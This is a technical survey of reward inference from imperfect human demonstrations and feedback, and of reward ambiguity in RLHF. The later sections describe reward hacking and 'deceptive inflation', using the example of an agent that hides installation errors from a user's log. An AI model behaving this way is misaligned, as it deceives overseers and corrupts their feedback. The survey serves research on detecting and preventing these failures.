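Suppose a perfect shopper always buys an item at 5, so its value to her, v, is at least 5. A friend with the same tastes refuses at 5, and the observer knows that her choices lose her at most 1 on average. Each refusal loses her v − 5, so v is at most 6. If she refuses only half the time, her average loss is half as large, and the observer can conclude only that v is at most 7. Poiani and colleagues prove in general that an action falls short of the best one by at most the agent's maximum average loss divided by how often the agent takes that action. An additional agent is therefore most informative if it behaves differently from the perfect one but loses little by doing so.

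Estimating these limits takes extra data. If the imperfect agent chooses at random between several actions, the observer may need many demonstrations to learn how often it takes each one. Poiani and colleagues' method also requires demonstrations from an optimal agent, which real records may not include.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes that requirement by relying on upper bounds on the agents' losses. Each bound must be high enough not to exclude a correct reward. The feasible set is the set of rewards that respect every bound, and adding agents can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Suppose an item is worth v to each of two shoppers. One buys it at 6, the other refuses it at 5, and each loses at most 0.5. The first choice means that v is at least 5.5 and the second that v is at most 5.5, so v is exactly 5.5, even though both shoppers made a mistake.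 If the observer had set both bounds at 1, v could be anything from 5 to 6.

Two theorems limit how badly the truly optimal policy can score under any reward in the feasible set:

- **Closeness.** Find the mixture of agents with the smallest sum of two numbers: the difference between its visits to states and actions and those of an optimal agent, and its average loss bound. The optimal policy's loss is at most this sum.
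- **Coverage.** The loss is at most δ if, for every reward that makes the optimal policy lose more than δ, some agent exposes the error. This agent must already be within δ of its loss bound under a correct reward. Moving from that reward to the wrong one must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than the agent's, which pushes the agent over its bound.

The second theorem holds even if every agent performs poorly, as long as they are good at different things. The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each simulated agent knew only one shortcut. The optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the agents' combined behaviour, which mostly ignored the shortcuts.

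This approach still leaves some of the old ambiguity, because a constant reward satisfies any loss bounds. To avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward that most clearly separates the agents from a baseline such as random behaviour. If the loss bounds are unknown, the suggested remedy is to start with loose ones and tighten them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs, but a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

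### Other kinds of feedback

An observer can also ask someone to compare two options instead of watching what they do. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) compared the expected information gain of demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway along its path. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly reliable, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people chose very suboptimally, even when beta was the same for both types of feedback.

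A person giving a demonstration chooses from everything they could do, and many of those options reveal nothing about the reward. Someone who chooses almost at random will usually pick one of these uninformative options. An observer who instead asks the person to compare options can leave the uninformative ones out.

Suppose the shopper has a favourite among four brands of coffee, and each brand is equally likely to be the favourite. The four are on a shelf with 16 other products, and her favourite is worth 1 more to her than any other product. The observer can either let her take any product from the shelf or ask her to choose between two of the four brands.

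| beta | Gain from a free choice among 20 (bits) | Gain from comparing two brands (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

The better kind of query therefore depends on beta. Beta may also differ between kinds of feedback, since steering a robot can be much harder than comparing two paths. Ghosal and colleagues estimate beta separately for each kind by first asking people to pursue a known reward. In a study where seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, this improved the inferred rewards compared with setting beta to 1. The improvement was especially large when the software could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample was small, however, and outside the laboratory it may be hard to get people to pursue a reward that isn't their own.

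If the observer must guess beta, a low guess is safer. Suppose v is 7, but the shopper mistakenly buys at a price of 8. The purchase favours v = 9 over v = 7 by only 1.6 to 1 if beta is set to 0.5, but by 148 to 1 if it is set to 5. A fitted beta also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who were too optimistic about their chances.

Comparisons can remove ambiguity that comes from planning. If the observer asks the shopper who took the bus whether she would rather sell her jar or buy another, her answer almost completely separates the two explanations for her trip. The observer still needs an error model for the answers, because they can contradict each other, as purchases can, and the observer must then infer which were mistakes.

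The person can also criticise the machine's own behaviour. When Brown and colleagues tested their ActiveVaR method this way, the learner showed a path from the riskiest state and a simulated person marked its good and bad parts. An earlier method that maximised information gain learned more from each path, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

### The errors themselves

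*Human irrationality* uses *mutual information*, the expected information gain from seeing an agent's complete policy, to measure how much known errors can reveal about the reward. The paper proves that a softmax agent's policy can identify the reward completely in cases where a perfect agent's policy provides no information.

A complete policy may take a long time to observe, though. A softmax shopper with beta = 2 refuses a jar priced at 5 about once in 400 offers if v is 8 and once in 3,000 if v is 9. An observer would need thousands of offers to distinguish these values, but only a few if the price were 8.5. Unlike these refusals, lapses are equally frequent whatever v is, so they only make the other choices harder to interpret.

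Short-sightedness can be informative much sooner. In a driving simulation, a car could merge between two others or overtake by leaving the road. Each driver had one of four equally likely rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, so identifying the reward with certainty provided 2 bits of information. The simulated drivers planned three, five or seven steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (bits) |
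|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.006 |

The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged regardless of what they wanted. The short-sighted drivers overtook if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed something about their reward. The paper suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

This kind of evidence shows how much the agent wants something, which sensible behaviour can hide, but it doesn't help an observer who can't tell the bias from the desire. The short-sighted drivers might equally have been far-sighted people who didn't mind leaving the road. In the simulations, treating a biased agent as a softmax agent sometimes gave worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often still better than assuming softmax choice. So an observer may not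 need an exact model of someone's bias, but does need independent evidence of its kind, for example from tasks where the person's goal is already known.

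## What ambiguous rewards mean for learning from human feedback

Comparisons are also one of the main ways developers teach language models what people want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators read pairs of answers and mark the better one in each pair. The developer trains a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Fitting the reward model is a form of reward inference, so annotators' mistakes can create the same kind of ambiguity as the shopper's.

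### From comparisons to a reward model

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Like Bayesian REX, this model uses softmax choice between two options, here with beta set to 1 and scores in place of Q-values. If A scores 2 more than B, an annotator should pick A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

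The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore doesn't change the result, and the constant can be different for every prompt. They choose one of these equivalent rewards by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

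If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the log-likelihood is concave, so contradictory comparisons alone can't produce separate peaks. Real reward models are neural networks, and the likelihood of their weights can have a great many peaks, many of which are duplicates. For example, the ten units in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their connections, in about 3.6 million ways without changing any score. To find out whether two trained networks represent different hypotheses, a developer should compare their scores rather than their weights.

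### How separate peaks return

Suppose an assistant shows the shopper two draft plans each day, one that buys a jar of coffee and one that doesn't. She prefers the first plan when the price is 8 and the second when it is 2. These comparisons have the same likelihood as her own purchase and refusal, so the posterior for v again has one peak if she never lapses and two if she sometimes does.

Annotators often contradict each other. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. Only some of this disagreement comes from lapses.

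Human feedback can be systematically biased. In the summary data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. The annotators may have wanted more detail, or they may have mistaken length for quality. Annotators may also mark an answer as better because they lack the information to see what is wrong with it. The data also usually come from many people, who may want different things.

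A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, and its likelihood treats every contradiction in the feedback as softmax noise, so the model doesn't reveal any of these rival explanations.

### When 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B

Suppose that 60% of annotators firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B. The best-fitting difference in score is the one that makes the probability of choosing A equal to 0.6:

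r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41

A single person with this difference would hardly care which answer they got. More data of the same kind doesn't help. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior has one peak at about 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the developer becomes very sure of a preference that nobody has.

Training can turn this weak average preference into a strong tendency to give one answer. The developer usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for large changes, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score / λ). If the original model gives A and B equally often, the new one gives A 60% of the time when λ is 1. When λ is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who firmly reject A almost always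 get it.

The developer could tell whether annotators are split or all nearly indifferent by asking each one the same question twice, some time apart. Nearly indifferent annotators would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time. Annotators with firm preferences, equivalent to a difference of 5 in score, would repeat it about 99% of the time. Ten annotators would all repeat their choices about 600 times as often if they were split as if they were all nearly indifferent. This test requires the developer to record who made each comparison.

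*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions they followed.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when feedback depends on information the reward model doesn't see, the model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. This ranking can differ from one based on average benefit. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, users gain 1.2 on average, but 80%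 of comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model therefore scores the answer without the grant ln 4, or about 1.39, higher.

Comparisons alone can't solve this problem in general, because they show which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any deterministic learning method will get the ranking of answers by average benefit wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons. The ranking is right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This is plausible when the variation comes from careless annotators, but not when it comes from differences in students' incomes.

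### Learning a distribution of scores

Their own method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. One version uses a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation, and the other assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's. For bell curves, this is

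P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it needn't shrink as data accumulate.

In the 60/40 case, the fraction inside the brackets must be 0.25. The means could differ by 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. We need other comparisons to tell which is right. The method also draws the two scores independently, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the same people who dislike B.

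Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public set of chatbot comparisons. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the training data didn't indicate which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers then checked whether each reward model gave a higher score to a safe answer or to a harmful one produced by a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The cautious versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

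| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

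Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the standard model until they scored answers cautiously. Caution works here because a helpful but harmful answer has a wide distribution, with high scores from one half of the data and low scores from the other. These results are for reward models, not for chatbots trained with them.

The method also measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves. When scores were modelled as normal distributions, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could therefore use the lower share to detect hidden context without knowing what it was.

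### Learning several rewards from rankings

A developer who suspects that annotators fall into groups can fit a separate reward for each group. Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information for this. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if each annotator ranks all three answers, only two of the six possible orders appear, which reveals the groups.

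Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. In their model, each annotator belongs to a group with some unknown probability and ranks the options by repeated softmax choice from those not yet ranked. They use MCMC to sample the posterior over the groups' rewards and sizes, then choose the ranking query with the highest expected information gain.

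They adapted an earlier theorem by Zhao and colleagues, which guarantees that rankings of K options can almost always identify M groups if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Two groups therefore require rankings of six options, and five groups require rankings of eight. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, as the example with three answers shows.

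In simulations with two groups, the typical error of a model with a single reward stayed roughly constant as rankings accumulated, while the error of a model with two rewards fell. Myers and colleagues then asked 24 people to rank paths in Lunar Lander. Before each ranking, they told the person either to land softly (probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (probability 0.4). The learning method had no access to these instructions. With well-chosen queries, it predicted later rankings as well after 9 or 10 queries as it did after 15 random ones. In a second study, pairs of people with different preferences ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on a shelf, and choosing the queries reduced the data needed by about 10%.

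The developer has to specify the number of groups in advance, but can try several numbers. Each group's reward may also be ambiguous. For language models, ranking six long answers takes much more work than comparing two, so recording annotators' identities may be easier.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a single careful annotator can mislead a reward model if some of the AI system's actions are hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by softmax on the expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so the reward it learns reflects how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is.

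One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try. The user therefore expects an empty log to be worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

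| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the installation with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts it with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't attempt it | 0 | −1 |

Standard RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors unless the user thinks that an empty log means a hidden failure at least 80% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gains by making the user overestimate its results. In the opposite problem, *overjustification*, the agent gives up too much true reward to stop the user from underestimating its results. If successful installations leave no message, for example, an agent with a suspicious user may learn to print long logs that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues proved that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks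 best to the user but isn't truly optimal shows at least one of these problems, compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

A developer who knows what the user sees and believes can include this in the likelihood. This corrects the error in the model, but the reward may still be ambiguous. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the user considers both cases equally likely, the feedback depends only on the average of their rewards. A reward of 6 for each case fits the feedback as well as 12 for a success with error messages suppressed and 0 for one without. An agent trained on the second set of rewards would still suppress error messages, and unlimited feedback couldn't correct it.

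This ambiguity produces a ridge in the posterior, but separate peaks can arise if the developer doesn't know what the user believes. For example, a user may prefer an empty log to an error message because they don't mind hidden failures, or because they don't suspect any.

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that modelled the user's beliefs in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other version found it in three cases. They attributed one of those successes to luck, since the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward when there is no such ambiguity.

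### Ensembles as rough posterior samples

Calculating the posterior over a large network's weights is impractical, so developers often use an *ensemble* instead, which is several reward models trained on the same data from different random starts. They treat an answer's score as reliable if the models agree on it and uncertain if the models disagree. The models are rough posterior samples at best because, like chains with dispersed starting points, they don't show how probable each mode is.

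Ensembles are mainly meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Suppose five reward models all score answer X at 3 but score answer Y at 9, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Y has the higher average, 3.6, although only one model scores it above X. Ranking answers by their lowest score, or by their average minus half the variance, puts X first.

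Coste and colleagues tested these three scoring rules in October 2023. A large reward model stood in for the human annotators, so they knew the true score of every answer. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its choices, sometimes after reversing a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. They then improved a language model's answers in two ways.

The first was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Reward hacking did not occur with the two cautious rules, but it did with plain averaging when the labels were noisy. The second was reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty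 for moving away from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with data from human annotators. They *pretrained* five networks of each size from scratch on general text, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but when two models with different pretraining picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal that the data left the reward ambiguous.

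Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members had different pretraining. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

Some errors survived even in the more varied ensembles. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and led the model to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers far from the data, where every member of the ensemble is wrong in the same direction.

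An ensemble whose members share an error is like a set of MCMC chains that all start in the same mode. It also can't correct a wrong error model. In the 60/40 case, every member would learn a difference of about 0.41, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the split between annotators.

Two papers from 2026 support the less optimistic view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a language model learned to solve school maths problems from the judgements of several other models. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while its score from the evaluators kept rising, because it had found faulty reasoning patterns that most evaluators accepted. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that averaging removes independent errors but leaves any shared bias.

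*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose five judges each score long answers 2 points too high. Accurate judges would give the same scores if long answers really were 2 points better. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of a maths answer, can distinguish the two cases.

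They also measured how much extra judges are worth. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are as good as

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

In another test, a weak language model attempted each maths problem 32 times, and five judges scored every attempt. At least one attempt was correct for 37% of the problems, but the attempt with the highest average score was correct for only 10%. Using all five judges was better than using one by about 3 percentage points on average, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores clearly beat the plain average.

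### Bayesian reward models

Other methods estimate the uncertainty of a single network. A *Laplace approximation* finds the MAP estimate of the weights and fits a bell curve there, with a width set by how sharply the posterior curves at that peak. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and uses the result to choose which comparisons to request. This takes little compute, but the approximation covers only one peak of the posterior and misses any others.

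*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Laplace approximations by the accuracy and calibration of their predictions. The network's size and starting point mattered most, and starting from a network already tuned to score answers would have improved much of the earlier work. However, Eisenstein's results suggest that ensemble members with the same starting point are likely to share errors, which may not show up in tests on ordinary comparisons.

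*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable to represent ambiguity in people's preferences and another to represent uncertainty about the network's final weights. More data should reduce the uncertainty about the weights, but not necessarily the ambiguity in preferences. In the 60/40 case, a developer could use this distinction to decide whether to collect more comparisons or find out why people disagree.

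A Bayesian method isn't necessarily cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) examines a standard way of treating reinforcement learning as inference, in which averaging over an uncertain reward r gives the effective reward

λ × log(average of exp(r / λ))

The effective reward is never lower than the ordinary average, and uncertainty raises it. For example, the shopper's jar at 4 gains her 5 or loses her 3 with equal probability. The average is 1, but with λ at 1 the effective reward is 4.3, almost as high as if the gain were certain. Training a language model this way would favour answers with uncertain scores, where reward hacking is most likely.

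### Bayesian IRL applied to language models

Bayesian IRL can also help someone find out what a language model has learned to pursue. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a reward from the difference between a model's answers before and after training:

1. They train a language model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward.
2. For each prompt, they pair an answer from the trained model with one from the original and treat the trained model's answer as the preferred one.
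3. They turn each answer into a list of fixed features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them.
4. They fit a bell curve to the posterior over the weights by variational inference, under a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a bell-shaped prior.
5. They repeat this with new pairs, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

The posterior narrowed in each of five rounds, and its predictions improved. Bou and colleagues then used the mean inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing repetitive, off-topic text that broke off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. On a separate helpfulness task, the inferred reward predicted about 73% of preferences correctly.

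These results show that the method can recover a usable reward when the features suit the task, but the posterior's narrowing is weak evidence. With this likelihood and prior, new comparisons cannot widen the best-fitting bell curve, even if they contradict earlier ones. In the 60/40 case, the posterior would also narrow steadily around 0.41. The better behaviour in later rounds may come from a more accurate mean, since training used only the mean.

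Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the uncertainty of an answer's reward and its distance from the training data. Much of this correlation arises because the reward is linear, so its variance grows as the features move away from zero. The uncertainty can help identify unfamiliar answers, but it isn't evidence that the reward is right for familiar ones.

The true posterior here has a single peak, so approximating it with a bell curve doesn't miss a second one. The assumptions have already excluded most rival explanations. To test whether a model avoids toxicity or only certain words, an auditor would need features that distinguish the two and prompts on which they lead to different answers.

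### How serious is the ambiguity?

Many reward functions can, in theory, fit the same behaviour and feedback, but a developer has other evidence in practice, and much of the ambiguity may not matter.

Pretrained knowledge can act as a strong prior. A language model learns from a huge amount of text in which people describe what they want and judge each other's mistakes. Suppose this text implies that 19 in 20 coffee drinkers in the shopper's position value a jar at about 9 and the rest at about 1. Her purchase at 8 and refusal at 2 fit both values equally well, so the probability of the high value stays at 95%. An assistant would gain little by asking her before it buys a jar at 4. The same text shows that people generally prefer to pay less, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argue behaviour can't supply.

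Written principles can reduce disagreement between annotators. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward, and suggest that this is reasonable when a written constitution or specification guides the evaluators' choices. Principles can also make hidden context explicit. If the developer records whether each comparison was about helpfulness or harmlessness, the reward model no longer has to merge the two. However, if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a rule that tells annotators to choose A moves the decision from the annotators to whoever writes the rule, without changing what the 40% want.

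Asking users directly works better in the 60/40 case. A chatbot that asks each user whether they want A or B can satisfy nearly everyone, while one that always gives A satisfies 60%. The admissions chatbot could similarly ask about income to find out when to mention the grant.

These remedies work best when their errors are independent of the errors in the feedback. Errors in pretrained knowledge often aren't independent, because the language model and the reward model may have learned from much the same text. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained separately still shared several errors. Someone also has to apply the principles, and an annotator who can't see a hidden failure will misapply a rule against hiding failures.

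Questioning the AI system directly raises the same difficulty when only the system has information about what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators ask the system about whatever they couldn't observe. But the developer would then need to check whether its answers were true, and Lang and colleagues describe reliable access to a system's internal information as an unsolved problem. If training rewards answers that merely sound good, it could distort these answers too.

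The optimistic view is therefore most convincing for everyday requests, where users know what they want, can see the result and can correct it. It is much less convincing for long tasks that nobody fully checks. For those tasks, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the evaluator's impression, such as running the installed software or paying for a complete inspection of a random sample of tasks. In the installation example, inspecting the error settings after some of the successes would let the user judge success with and without suppressed errors separately, which the user can't do from the log alone.
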